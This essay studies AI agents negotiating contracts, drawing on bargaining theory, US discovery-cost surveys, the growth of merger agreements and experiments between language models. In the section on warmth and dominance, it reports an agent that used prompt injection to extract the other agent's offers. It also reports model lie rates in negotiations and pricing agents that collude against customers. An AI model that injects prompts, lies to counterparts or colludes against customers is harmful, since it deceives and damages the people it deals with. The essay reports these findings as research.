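AI agents might help most by bringing more parties into a negotiation. Ausubel and colleagues report that when equal numbers of buyers and sellers trade in one market, the loss from private information shrinks with the square of that number, so doubling both sides cuts it to about a quarter. An agent that can negotiate with thirty suppliers at once makes such a market easier to arrange, at least for standard goods.

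Using honest agents doesn't solve the problem either, because the principals still decide what to tell them. If both agents reported the true figures and split the difference, every worthwhile trade would go through. But a buyer who values an item at $600, when the seller's cost is $300, pays $450 if it tells its agent the truth and $400 if it says $500. The theorem already covers this, since Myerson and Satterthwaite treat any bargaining game as equivalent to one in which the parties report to an intermediary who plays for them. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) examines AI agents in the intermediary's role. Using models from five providers, it found that principals gained by exaggerating to their agents when there was a cap on how far the agents would go for them.

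### Choosing a tougher agent

A principal can also choose an agent whose aims differ from its own. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to concede, for example by sending a representative who has no authority to accept less than a fixed demand. The other side then has to choose between meeting that demand and getting no deal.

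Suppose the hospital and the supplier each choose a flexible or a tough agent before they bargain over the $240,000 surplus. Two flexible agents split it equally, while a tough agent gets three-quarters against a flexible one. Two tough agents also split it equally when they reach a deal, but some of their negotiations fail.

| Hospital's agent | Supplier's agent | Hospital gets on average | Supplier gets on average |
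|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible | Flexible | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Tough | Flexible | $180,000 | $60,000 |
| Flexible | Tough | $60,000 | $180,000 |
| Tough | Tough (40% fail) | $72,000 | $72,000 |
| Tough | Tough (60% fail) | $48,000 | $48,000 |

If 40% of negotiations between tough agents fail, each side does better with a tough agent whatever the other chooses. Both therefore choose one, and each ends up $48,000 worse off than if both had chosen flexible agents. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If 60% fail, a side facing a tough agent does better with a flexible one. The game is then chicken, in which each side tries to be first to show that its agent is tough and that nobody can change its instructions.

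Fershtman and Judd found the same trap in competition between companies, in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987). If an owner rewards a manager partly for sales, the manager produces more, and a rival who sees this produces less. When both owners do it, both companies produce more and earn less.

All this assumes that each side can see how the other has instructed its agent. In *Game-Playing Agents* (1991), the economist Michael Katz considered the case where it can't. If the supplier doesn't know what the hospital's prompt says, changing the prompt can't frighten the supplier into conceding, so the hospital may as well tell its agent to bargain as the hospital itself would. Economists have since found exceptions in games where players take turns, as negotiators do. An AI agent's prompt is normally private, and a firm can show the other side one prompt and run another, which weakens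 the case for tough agents. But the choice of model may be easier to observe, and a model known for refusing to concede would give its user some of Schelling's advantage.

Visible instructions can also support cooperation. *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) shows that if everyone knows what each agent's contract says, any efficient outcome can become the only equilibrium. If the hospital and the supplier each publish an instruction to sign at $10 a box and at no worse price, their agents have nothing left to negotiate. The principals still have to choose which efficient outcome they want, and the hospital would prefer a price of $9.

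Publishing instructions also has a drawback, because the prompt can reveal private information, such as the hospital's willingness to pay up to $12. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that some conditional commitment schemes require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies commitments that the other side can check afterwards, which might let a firm keep its prompt secret until the deal is done.

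A less ambitious idea is to leave the agents as tough as they are but reduce what each side loses when they clash. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) considers programs that bargain on behalf of their owners and "renegotiate" whenever their usual strategies would end in an inefficient outcome. In the glove deal, both sides might instruct their agents to call a mediator instead of walking away. If mediation costs each side $10,000 and the mediator splits the surplus equally, each side gets $110,000 instead of nothing when negotiation fails. If 40% of negotiations between tough agents fail, mediation raises each side's average gain from $72,000 to $116,000.

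If both sides keep the same agents, the mediator leaves neither worse off. But by reducing the losses from a clash, it may change which agents the principals choose. In the game of chicken, the hospital was getting $180,000 because it had scared the supplier into sending a flexible agent. Once a mediator is available, the supplier no longer needs to give way, so both sides send tough agents and the hospital gets $114,000. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) illustrates the problem with a choice between letting Alice and Bob play chicken and giving them $5 each. The better option for Alice depends on whether she or Bob would have given way.

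Some recent theory treats owners' choice of instructions for their agents as a game. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) compares six strategies that GPT-5 mini produced for agents setting prices, and finds two that rational owners would stick with. One is cooperative, which in that setting means sellers collude against their customers. Cooperation between a buyer and a seller would be more welcome, but these results concern prices, not contracts.

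### Whether a model can have a reputation

The problem of tough agents is much older than AI. Gilson and Mnookin argue in *Disputing Through Agents* (1994) that legal representatives can also get their clients out of it. They start with two litigants, Able and Baker, who dispute $100. Each can hand over all its relevant information or hide what hurts it. If both are open, each gets $50. If both hide things, each spends $15 to uncover some of what the other has hidden, and nets $35. If only one hides things, it gets $70 and the other nets $15. Whatever the other side does, each does better by hiding things, so they end up with $35 each.

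Now suppose each must hire a lawyer, and some lawyers have a reputation for cooperating. The clients reveal whom they have hired before the case begins. A client who has hired a cooperative lawyer can switch at no cost if the other side has hired an aggressive one, but nobody can change lawyers once the case begins. Choosing a cooperative lawyer is therefore not a risk, and if both clients do so, each gets $50. The lawyer stays cooperative under pressure because a reputation for cooperating earns higher fees, and helping one client cheat would destroy it.

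Croson and Mnookin (1997), in *Does Disputing Through Agents Enhance Cooperation?*, tested the clients' half of this argument on 86 Harvard law students, who earned real money. Each student chose an agent to play ten rounds of a similar game. Only 17.5% chose the cooperative agent when they had to commit without seeing the other side's choice, against 76.1% when they could see it and then switch. When switching was allowed, nine students faced an uncooperative agent, and all nine switched. The cooperative agents could not misbehave, so the experiment shows that people will hire trustworthy agents, but not whether a market would produce them.

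In some ways, a widely used AI model is better placed than a human to play the cooperative lawyer. A company can replace its agent in minutes if the other side uses an aggressive one. Anyone can test a model in thousands of practice deals, whereas a lawyer's reputation takes years to form and spreads by word of mouth. Gilson and Mnookin worry that an important client can pressure a lawyer into cheating, but a developer with millions of users has little reason to risk its reputation for one customer.

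The rule against later changes is a bigger problem. Litigants rarely replace a lawyer halfway through because the new one has to learn the whole case at the client's expense. An AI agent can pass the file to another model in seconds, or its owner can rewrite the prompt overnight. The hospital could therefore start with a cooperative agent, collect the supplier's disclosures, and finish with an aggressive one.

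The prompt also makes it hard to know whose reputation is at stake. If an agent hides a defect in the gloves, the supplier may have told it to, and the developer may never hear of it. A reputation can suffer without proof that would satisfy a court, but the injured side has to know what happened. Gilson and Mnookin rely on the opposing lawyer to notice, yet even lawyers struggle to tell hard bargaining from a breach of faith. For example, forty new exceptions in a draft could be an attack or just thoroughness.

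How much a model cooperates may also change with each release. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tests language models on 38 games and finds that cooperation differs between developers and between generations. A supplier that has learned to trust one version would have to build that trust again with the next.

Repeat business could help sustain cooperation instead. Gilson and Mnookin doubt that the many moves within one lawsuit do so, because both sides can see the end coming. Each expects the other to cheat in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. A hospital that reorders gloves every year has no known last round with its supplier. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) argues that agents which reason about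 the other side's future moves can settle into cooperation in such games, while agents that look only at the current round generally cannot. The firm would have to tell its agent in the prompt that future orders matter.

Lawyers who want to prolong a case for the fees can collude against their clients, and the nearest parallel in AI is a single provider supplying the agents for both sides. *Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) models providers that instruct many clients at once. It finds that shared instructions change the strategic situation only if one provider's model may fill more than one role in the same deal. The hospital and the supplier therefore face the same game as before if they use different providers, but if both might use the same one, that provider has a reason to care about their combined earnings. Even then, cooperation may not spread. In one of the paper's examples, the only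 equilibrium has one provider telling all its clients to cooperate and its rival telling all its clients to defect.

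## The historical record: discovery costs and the growth of merger agreements

The cost of handling text has already fallen sharply for lawyers once, starting in the 1990s, as companies moved from paper to email and shared drives and their lawyers got better word processors and search software. Researchers have since measured what companies spend on discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents to the other. They have also measured the length of merger agreements, the contracts by which one company buys another.

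### How each side runs up the other's bill

Suppose the hospital sues its glove supplier over a bad batch. The hospital's lawyers spend an hour writing a request for every document about the gloves from the past three years. The supplier has to collect the documents, and its lawyers have to read each one to decide whether it falls within the request and whether it is privileged, meaning that it contains confidential legal advice and can stay private. If there are 100,000 documents and the lawyers review 50 an hour at $60 an hour, the request costs the supplier $120,000.

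The supplier can burden the hospital in return by handing over 40,000 documents that relate to gloves in some way. The inspection report that the hospital needs is somewhere among them, and finding it at the same speed and rate costs the hospital up to $48,000.

Curl and colleagues trace this behaviour to two features of discovery. The side that holds the documents knows what is in them and wants to reveal as little as possible, but it also has to search them for its opponent and pay for the search. The side requesting documents can therefore get a larger settlement by making the search expensive. If the supplier expects to lose $80,000 at trial, it should be willing to pay up to $200,000 to settle before the review starts, even though the hospital's case is no stronger. Curl and colleagues also mention a side that printed its documents on dark red, foul-smelling paper, so that the opposing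 lawyers could barely read them and felt sick when they tried.

Digitization changed both the cost of checking each document and the number of documents to check. Software can take only seconds to find every email that mentions latex, but a company that once kept a few cabinets of memos now keeps every message, draft and attachment. If checking a document costs a fifth as much and there are ten times as many to check, the total cost doubles.

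Companies also keep more than their lawsuits need. *Preservation Costs Survey* (Hubbard, 2014) gathered data from 128 companies and found that, on average, they collected and reviewed slightly less than half of what they had preserved for lawsuits. Companies told Hubbard that they kept too much because the law on deleting files was unclear and they feared penalties. Employees' time made up perhaps 90% of the cost of preservation, and Hubbard estimated the total at more than $40 million a year for the largest companies. Technology had not reduced the cost of that time. The survey was commissioned by the Civil Justice Reform Group, which is run by the top lawyers of very large companies, and those companies stood to gain from looser rules.

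### Two surveys, two pictures

The most quoted figures on rising costs come from the *Litigation Cost Survey of Major Companies* (2010), which the Civil Justice Reform Group ran with two other business groups, Lawyers for Civil Justice and the U.S. Chamber Institute for Legal Reform. Of the 200 largest American companies surveyed, 37 replied. On average they spent $66 million each on litigation in 2000 and $115 million in 2008. The figures cover a company's annual payments to outside lawyers, experts and other suppliers for all its US lawsuits, but exclude settlements and judgments. Curl and colleagues attach these sums to lawsuits with more than $250,000 in legal fees, but that threshold belongs to other parts of the survey.

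Among the 20 companies that answered for every year, average costs rose from $66 million in 2000 to $140 million in 2008, so the overall rise did not come from the increase in respondents, from 20 for 2000 to 36 for 2008. Costs also rose as a share of US revenue, from 0.34% to 0.57% when the organisers left out two extreme cases.

That still doesn't show that discovery caused the rise. Many companies could not separate discovery from their other legal costs, and the organisers decided they had too little data to report a trend. For 2008, 20 companies reported average discovery costs of about $620,000 per major case, compared with outside legal fees of about $2 million. The average discovery cost for 2006 was nearly $3 million, but only four companies supplied figures. In major cases that went to trial in 2008, the parties produced nearly 5 million pages on average, and about 4,800 of them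 became exhibits. That ratio of about a thousand to one suggests waste, but lawyers may have to read many pages to find the few that matter.

The survey's organisers wanted courts to limit discovery and recruited respondents on that basis. The invitation, signed by the top lawyers of Exxon Mobil, 3M and other companies, warned that "Unless we participate, our interests and concerns will not be addressed." Companies with large discovery bills had the most reason to respond. Only one of some 743 disputes over electronic discovery ended with the court shifting the cost, a result that is harder to attribute to who responded. It means that a lawyer who asks for too much almost never has to pay for it.

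Lee and Willging (2009), in *Federal Judicial Center National, Case-Based Civil Rules Survey*, found much smaller sums. They work for the research agency of the US federal courts, and they asked lawyers about particular cases that had closed in late 2008. Nearly half of those they invited answered. Where there was any discovery, the median case cost the plaintiff $15,000 and the defendant $20,000 in total. (Hubbard quotes the $20,000 as the cost of discovery alone, which it isn't.)

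Lee and Willging repeated some questions from a 1997 survey, so their results come closest to a before-and-after comparison of the move to digital documents. The figures for defendants are below, in 2008 dollars. One case in twenty costs more than the 95th percentile.

| Defendants' lawyers reported | 1997 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost, median case | $20,043 | $20,000 |
| Total cost, 95th percentile | $200,438 | $300,000 |
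| Discovery as a share of total cost, median | 50% | 27% |
| Discovery as a share of the sum at stake, median | 3% | 3.3% |

Defendants' costs in the ordinary case were the same as before, and discovery made up a smaller share of them. In the most expensive cases, defendants' costs rose by half. Plaintiffs' costs rose 12% at the median and 5% at the 95th percentile, and Lee and Willging warn that two surveys are not enough to establish a trend. But a split between ordinary and exceptional cases would fit Hubbard's finding that 5% of legal matters account for more than half of all notices telling employees to preserve documents. It would also mean that the surveys behind the $20,000 and $115 million figures could both be right. The three business groups objected that about a third of Lee and Willging's cases concerned civil rights and that many of the lawyers worked alone or in small firms.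 That is a good reason not to apply the $20,000 figure to companies like Exxon Mobil, or the $115 million figure to smaller litigants.

Costs also depended on whether discovery ran in both directions. Defendants' lawyers reported a median cost of $15,000 in cases without electronic discovery. The median was $20,000 when their client only requested electronic documents, $25,000 when it only produced them, and $60,000 when it did both. Retaliation would produce this pattern, but so would large disputes in which both sides have many documents to request. The Federal Judicial Center's *Litigation Costs in Civil Cases* (2010) analyzed many such factors together and found that contentiousness between the parties helped explain defendants' costs but not plaintiffs'.

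Lawyers' general opinions are gloomier than their accounts of their own cases. In a 2009 survey by the American Bar Association's Section of Litigation, 83% believed that cost forces parties to settle cases that should not settle on the merits. Yet most of Lee and Willging's respondents thought that the cost of discovery had made no difference to settlement in the case they had just closed. Similarly, 34% of plaintiffs' lawyers thought that the first complaint had made the central issues clear in their own case, but only 10% thought this happened in a typical one. Lawyers who say that the other side always abuses discovery are probably exaggerating in the same way.

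### Software that reads, and a rule about proportion

In *Where the Money Goes* (2012), a study for the research organisation RAND, Pace and Zakaras broke down the cost of producing electronic documents in lawsuits. They had usable data on 57 cases from eight very large companies, but the companies chose the cases themselves, so the sample is not representative. Computers had made documents easy to gather, but lawyers still had to read them. Typically, 73 cents of every dollar went on reviewing the documents, 19 cents on processing them and 8 cents on collecting them.

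Pace and Zakaras saw little hope of getting reviewers to read faster. The fastest rate anyone claimed for ordinary review was 100 documents an hour, or 36 seconds each. In that time, a trained speed reader can skim about a page and a half and take in half of it. Reviewers were not very consistent either. In one study, seven teams of lawyers with the same training and instructions reviewed the same 28,000 documents, in groups of related items. One team judged 23% of the groups relevant, and another judged 54%.

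They put more faith in predictive coding, in which software learns from lawyers' decisions:

1. Lawyers read a sample of the documents and mark which ones are relevant or privileged.
2. The software scores every other document by how likely it is to match.
3. Lawyers check a new sample of those scores, and the software adjusts.
4. When the lawyers and the software rarely disagree, the lawyers read only the documents that the software has picked out.

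One study estimated that predictive coding would have saved 80% of the lawyers' hours on a set of documents that people had already reviewed. If review is 73% of the cost, that saving would cut the whole bill by 58%, before the software company's fee. Even so, none of the eight companies was using predictive coding for review, and Pace and Zakaras found no publicised case of anyone doing so by the end of 2011. Judges had neither approved nor rejected the method, few lawyers wanted to go first, and outside law firms stood to lose their main source of income from discovery.

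The 58% figure also assumes that the number of documents stays the same, which depends partly on the judge. Since 2015 the federal rules have limited discovery to what is "proportional to the needs of the case". The *Buyer's Guide* from Decover, which sells legal software, lists the six factors a judge weighs, including the amount in dispute and whether the burden of a request outweighs its likely benefit. In the guide's example, a party facing a $460,000 review in a $1.2 million dispute can argue that the request is disproportionate.

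The rule may not reduce spending when technology improves. The law professors Engstrom and Gelbach, whom Curl and colleagues cite, point out that judges may allow broader requests once each document costs less to produce. Suppose a judge thinks $100,000 is a reasonable amount to spend on review. That pays for 50,000 documents at $2 each, or 500,000 at 20 cents each. Total spending stays the same, as in the contest model. A limit on the number of documents would pass the savings on to the parties, but the judge would have to guess in advance how many documents the case needs.

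Nobody has good figures on how the rule affected costs. The Bolch Judicial Institute's *National Case-Based Survey of Counsel Regarding Discovery, Electronic Discovery, Litigation Practices* (2019) put similar questions to lawyers whose cases had closed in late 2018, but only 91 replied, too few to draw conclusions from. The main cost surveys therefore cover a period before both the rule and the widespread use of predictive coding.

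### When both sides hire a lawyer

Ashenfelter and colleagues could measure what people got for their money, which cost surveys can't show, because each of their New Jersey cases had a winner. From 1978 to 1995, police and firefighters who could not agree with their town on pay went to final-offer arbitration by default. Each side named a wage increase, and the arbitrator had to choose one of the two figures.

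Ashenfelter and colleagues assume that an arbitrator first decides what increase would be reasonable and then picks the closer offer, and that a lawyer helps by shifting that judgment. They estimated the size of the shift from how often each side won when neither side, one side or both sides had a lawyer, adjusting for the size of the offers.

Suppose a town's wage bill is $10 million, a lawyer costs $20,000, and hiring one moves the expected award by half a percentage point, or $50,000. If only the union hires a lawyer, it gains $30,000 and the town loses $50,000. The town can cut its loss to $20,000 by hiring one too. The lawyers' effects on the award then cancel out, and each side is $20,000 worse off than if neither had hired one. This is a prisoner's dilemma whenever the shift is worth more than the fee.

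The New Jersey estimates fit that description. Lawyers were worth about as much to employers as to unions, so their effects cancelled out when both sides hired one. Ashenfelter and colleagues also report strong incentives to hire a lawyer in disputes over dismissals, in cases that a Pittsburgh court sent to arbitration, and in custody disputes in California. They found some evidence that lawyers in New Jersey helped in the early years by moderating their clients' biases, but this did not last.

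The result gives reason to doubt that repeat business will keep AI agents in check. A town and its police union negotiate again at every pay round, and during the months of hearings each can see whether the other has hired a lawyer. In theory, this lets them sustain an agreement not to hire lawyers, but the use of lawyers gradually spread until nearly every town and union had one.

The study is a limited guide to contracts. The parties chose whether to hire a lawyer, so those who did may have differed in other ways. They were also arguing about a single number, so they could not trade one issue for another. Ashenfelter and colleagues note that lawyers could increase the total gain where several issues are open, and a supply contract has many.

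### Why merger agreements got longer

Contracts grew longer during the same years. Coates, a Harvard law professor whose study Curl and colleagues cite, found that merger agreements went from 35 single-spaced pages in 1996 to 88 in 2016, or nearly 5% a year. They also became harder to read, rising from grade 20 (postgraduate level) to grade 30 on a scale based on years of schooling.

Coates argues that the extra length and complexity were a necessary and valuable response to new legal risks. This is easy to believe for large deals. In a $1 billion purchase, a clause that removes a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing the whole price is worth $1 million, which pays for a lot of drafting. Lawyers on later deals can then copy the clause for almost nothing. For a glove contract with a joint surplus of $240,000, most of the extra pages would not be worth drafting at lawyers' rates.

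The law professors Anderson and Manns take a less flattering view. They argue that lawyers inherit much of the text from earlier deals and that the result is inefficient. Copying seems likely to lengthen contracts even when the parties aren't fighting. A lawyer can add a clause in minutes, but can safely delete one only after working out why it was there and whether anyone still needs it. AI agents could help, since checking 88 pages for obsolete clauses is tedious work that no client wants to pay a person for. They could also make the problem worse if they learn drafting from the same agreements and treat every inherited clause as normal.

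Rivalry between the two sides' lawyers is a third possible cause, but a page count can't distinguish it from the others. Privacy policies also became longer and more complex over a similar period, even though companies write them without negotiating with customers. Documents can therefore grow without an opposing side, so the 53 extra pages in a merger agreement are not in themselves evidence of escalation. To test for escalation, a researcher would need the successive drafts of each deal, to see whether sellers regularly responded to new clauses from buyers by adding exceptions.

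Curl and colleagues cite scholars who argue that German contracts do much the same job as American ones with fewer words. Curl and colleagues suggest that long contracts might be necessary only in a legal system as adversarial as the American one, where the risk of litigation is high. The business groups' survey is consistent with this. In 2008 its respondents spent 0.51% of their US revenue on litigation in the US, but only 0.06% of their foreign revenue on litigation abroad, although fewer than half of them could answer that question. German law also fills in many terms that the parties leave out, which would shorten contracts even if lawsuits were just as common. Either way, much of the difference in length comes from the courts and the law. Even cooperative AI agents might have good reason to write a longer contract under New York law than under German law.

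### Will AI repeat the pattern?

Curl and colleagues expect AI to affect legal costs as digital discovery did unless the legal system changes. If legal advantage is relative, as they argue, cheaper contracts and court motions do not make it cheaper to close a deal or settle a dispute. In *Why AI Won’t Revolutionize Law (At Least Not Yet)* (2026), a podcast that Rozenshtein hosted, Curl imagines both sides doing a hundred times as much work and reaching the same result.

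They apply the argument to deals, using an example from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. In a merger, the seller's lawyers try to disclose as little as they lawfully can, and the buyer's lawyers decide what to ask and which assurances to demand in response. The lawyers can always add another question or clause, so the extra work can use up any time saved.

Clients struggle to stop this because legal work is hard for them to judge, even afterwards. A hospital that never has a dispute with its supplier can't tell whether page 60 of the contract prevented one or did nothing. A lawyer who bills by the hour has little reason to question whether the page is needed. AI agents remove the hourly bill, but a provider that charges by the amount of text its model reads and writes has a similar incentive to favor longer contracts.

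Discovery is a weaker precedent than this argument needs. Curl and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is too limited to show how digital documents affected costs. The rise from $66 million to $115 million covers all litigation, and the median federal case cost defendants no more in 2009 than in 1997. The record supports only the narrower claim that cheaper search did not reduce the cost of the largest cases.

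Surveys from 2008 and 2009 may also have been too early to show savings in discovery. In the same podcast, Narayanan recalls that factory owners gained little when they first replaced steam boilers with electricity. The savings came about 40 years later, after they had rearranged their factories to suit the new power source. Discovery may have been at a similar early stage when the surveys were done, with lawyers searching by computer but still reading everything themselves.

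Deals are also less adversarial than lawsuits, as Curl and colleagues concede. One reason is that a court compels discovery. The closest equivalent in a merger is due diligence, in which the buyer asks to see the target company's records before signing. The seller can refuse a request and accept a lower price, or look for another buyer. A buyer that asks for too much may lose a company it wants. Each side therefore has a reason, which litigants lack, to keep the other's costs down.

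That protection weakens when one side has no alternative. A supplier with only one customer may accept a 300-page draft that it would otherwise reject. Contract negotiations also lack the page limits and proportionality rule that lawyers face in a lawsuit, so no outside authority keeps a contract in proportion to the value of the goods.

The agents' records could also add to discovery costs later. If the hospital and the supplier end up in court, each may ask for everything the other's agent wrote about the deal, including prompts, discarded drafts and messages. Human negotiators settle many points by telephone and leave little written record, but two agents that exchanged 5,000 pages in an afternoon would leave all of them to be searched.

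## Experiments in which AI agents bargain over price and fixed issues

Discovery bills and merger agreements show how lawyers responded when text became easier to produce, but AI agents may bargain differently. Since 2025, researchers have run more than 200,000 negotiations between pairs of language models, using a program to calculate what each side gained.

In most of these experiments, researchers make one agent the buyer and the other the seller, or one the recruiter and the other the job candidate. Each agent receives private figures, such as the most it may pay or the number of points each outcome is worth to it. The two then exchange messages and offers for a limited number of rounds. If they agree, the program calculates each side's payoff from the terms. If they don't, each side gets its outside option.

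Suppose the hospital and its glove supplier have agreed on a price and still have two issues to settle.

| Change | Worth to hospital | Worth to supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly instead of monthly deliveries | +$9,000 | −$3,000 |
| Payment after 30 days instead of 90 | −$2,000 | +$8,000 |

If they make both changes, the hospital gains $7,000 and the supplier gains $5,000, for a joint surplus of $12,000. If they meet halfway on each issue, they gain only about half of that. An experimenter who sees both columns can calculate this share, but hardly anyone could in a real deal, because each side keeps its column private.

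This design measures how often agents agree, how many rounds they take, how much of the surplus they capture and how they split it. It can't show whether agents write longer or vaguer contracts, because the researchers fix the list of issues in advance. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) includes a licensing case in which some payments depend on a later approval, but the researchers wrote that contingency and left the agents to agree on the terms.

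### Warmth and dominance

The largest experiment was a competition that MIT researchers held in February 2025, using models from OpenAI. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) report in *Advancing AI Negotiations* that 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. The agents met in a round-robin of 180,098 negotiations over a rental contract, a job offer and the price of a chair.

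Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 score every prompt from 0 to 100 on warmth (being friendly and interested in the other side's needs) and on dominance (being firm and pressing one's own case). A prompt could score high on both.

Warm agents did better than cold ones overall, mainly because they reached more deals. In completed rental and job deals, they earned fewer points than cold agents. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but more of their negotiations failed. Even counting those failures, they did better in the negotiations over the chair. In the rental and job negotiations, where the two sides could trade one issue for another, dominance made no significant difference to an agent's overall score.

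Warm agents in the transcripts asked more questions and expressed more gratitude. Both habits were associated with more deals, which may explain how warmth helped agents reach agreement. Dominant agents had longer conversations, and long conversations more often ended without a deal.

The participants chose their own prompts, so people who wrote warm prompts may have written prompts that were also better in other ways. The competition also rewarded agents for leaving a good impression on the other side, as rated by an AI model, but a good impression is worth little to a hospital that will never deal with the supplier again. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that a party with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating however coldly the other side treats it. The glove supplier is in this position because it has no other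 buyer.

Some participants found tactics that would not work on people. One of the agents that claimed the most value used prompt injection, text that the other model mistakes for an instruction. It asked the other agent to reveal the offers it was prepared to make. If the other agent then proposed something worse, the injecting agent replied, "how am I supposed to do that?" Its counterparts' satisfaction with the negotiation put it in the bottom 12% of agents on that measure. This advantage probably won't last, because developers can train models to ignore such requests, and attackers will then look for new ones. The two sides would then be competing in security spending, even if the contracts stayed the same length.

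The agent that earned the most points in the rental and job negotiations was prompted to work out both sides' priorities, its own limits and possible trades before making an offer, and to keep this reasoning hidden. It also ranked in the 99th percentile for joint surplus and received the second-highest satisfaction rating from the agents it met. Unlike prompt injection, this tactic remains useful when both sides adopt it.

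Lying seems to help surprisingly little. In PieArena, going from never lying to always lying, relative to the other side, was associated with only 3.2 percentage points more of the surplus. Lie rates varied by model, from about 11% for Grok-4 to about 40% for Gemini-3-Pro. Models lied more when price was the only issue. The rate for OpenAI's o4-mini-high rose from 6% in negotiations over several issues to 47% in those over price alone. Zhu, Cui and colleagues suggest that this is because claims about costs or rival offers are hard to check, and in a price negotiation there is little else to talk about.

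### High opening offers

In December 2026, Yale publicised an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models. Yale did not name the models, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026). The analysis is almost certainly *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* by Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), which dates from April, comes mostly from Yale and has the same number of models and negotiations. The models were already old by December, and newer ones have since replaced them all.

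Each model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 products. A deal could benefit both sides for 400 of the products, while for the other 200 the seller's minimum was above the buyer's maximum. The seller posted a price first, and the two then bargained for up to ten rounds. The table shows results for the 400 products where both sides could benefit, and the shares cover completed deals.

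| Model | Share of surplus as buyer | Deals closed as buyer | Share of surplus as seller | Deals closed as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 47% | 98% | 77% | 96% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro (Google) | 45% | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 35% | 94% | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 34% | 94% | 58% | 95% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash (Google) | 24% | 86% | 58% | 95% |

As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its own minimum, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded faster than any other seller. Gemini-2.5-Pro conceded most slowly and closed the fewest deals as a seller. This suggests that o3 did well because it opened high and was then willing to concede. As a buyer, Gemini-2.5-Flash made the largest concessions, yet it got the worst terms and closed the fewest deals.

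That last result can be consistent with the MIT finding that warm agents close more deals, because a warm agent can still bargain hard. It can ask friendly questions and still open at three times its cost. The prompts also differed. Participants in the MIT competition wrote their own, so the results compare strategies. Bergemann and colleagues gave every model the same prompt, which already recommended aggressive opening offers and shrinking concessions, so their tournament mostly shows which models can carry out a tough strategy well.

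Toughness also led some opponents to accept bad deals. Where no worthwhile deal existed, GPT-4.1 sold below its minimum in 11.5% of its negotiations with o3, and Gemini-2.5-Flash did so in 9.5%. This never happened when o3 negotiated with itself.

### When both sides are tough

When o3 bargained against itself, the seller took 68% of the surplus and the buyer 32%. Against the other four models, o3 averaged 79% as a seller and 51% as a buyer. A firm that used o3 to buy and sell equally often would therefore get about 65% of the surplus against the other models, but only 50% once everyone used o3, because two identical agents can't both come out ahead. Whether two tough agents fail to agree matters more than this even split.

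Two o3 agents rarely failed to reach a deal with each other. As a buyer, o3 closed 98% of deals on average across five sellers, including o3 itself. It therefore failed in at most about 10% of its negotiations with itself, and the rate would be that high only if it closed every deal with the other four. In the earlier glove example, 40% of negotiations between tough agents failed, which cost the two sides $96,000 on average. A 10% failure rate would cost them $24,000. But o3 was willing to concede, so this result is weak evidence about two agents whose principals have forbidden them to.

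Liang and Xu varied toughness more directly by telling agents how much their payoff would shrink with each round of delay, from 10% for a patient agent to 60% for the least patient. The buyer got 71% of the surplus on average when it was patient and the seller was not, and 40% when the roles were reversed. Two patient agents agreed in 98% of negotiations, compared with about 99% for the other combinations. They took 3.4 rounds instead of roughly 3, and captured just as much of the surplus before losses from delay were subtracted. Patience on both sides did little damage, at least when each agent knew how patient the other was. Without that knowledge, an agent that wrongly expects the other side to give in could hold out for too long.

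Another way to study the question is to treat the choice of agent as a game and estimate its payoffs by experiment, which researchers call an empirical game. They run every possible pairing many times, put the average results in a table, and look for a cell in which neither side would do better by switching agents on its own. Liang and Xu ran every pairing of three flagship models, so their averages for the buyer's share of the surplus fill such a table, though they did not analyse their results this way.

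| Buyer's agent | Seller uses GPT-5.2 | Seller uses Gemini-3-Pro | Seller uses Qwen3-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 43% | 66% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 54% | 54% | 79% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59% | 61% | 91% |

The buyer does best with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, whichever agent the seller uses. A seller facing Qwen3-Max does best with GPT-5.2, which gets the seller 41% of the surplus. If both sides knew these figures, the buyer would choose Qwen3-Max and the seller would choose GPT-5.2. This pair captured more than 98% of the available surplus, so competition over agents affected how the two sides split the surplus but wasted almost none of it.

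The table also shows why average rankings can mislead. Liang and Xu call Gemini-3-Pro the strongest model in mixed pairings, which is true if a firm doesn't know which model it will face. But a firm that only buys would have done better with Qwen3-Max, even though that model was by far the worst seller. As sellers, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro differ by two percentage points, which could be chance. All three models have successors, so the method is now more useful than these particular results.

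### What stronger models add

Liang and Xu judged the agents by comparing them with perfectly rational bargainers. In their game, a seller makes goods for $30 a unit and a shop sells them for $60. The shop knows whether to expect demand of about 80 units or about 40, but the seller does not. They must agree on a quantity and a total payment. The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side follows its best plan given its beliefs and updates those beliefs sensibly after every offer. For example, an order for 40 units may mean that demand is low, or that the shop is hiding high demand to pay less.

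In theory, rational bargainers agree after 1.25 rounds on average and capture nearly all of the surplus. Nine models, each bargaining against itself, agreed in 98.9% of 2,160 negotiations and captured 95.4% of the surplus, but took about three rounds. This was partly because sellers who went first tended to propose about 60 units, halfway between the two levels of demand, which suited neither low-demand nor high-demand shops.

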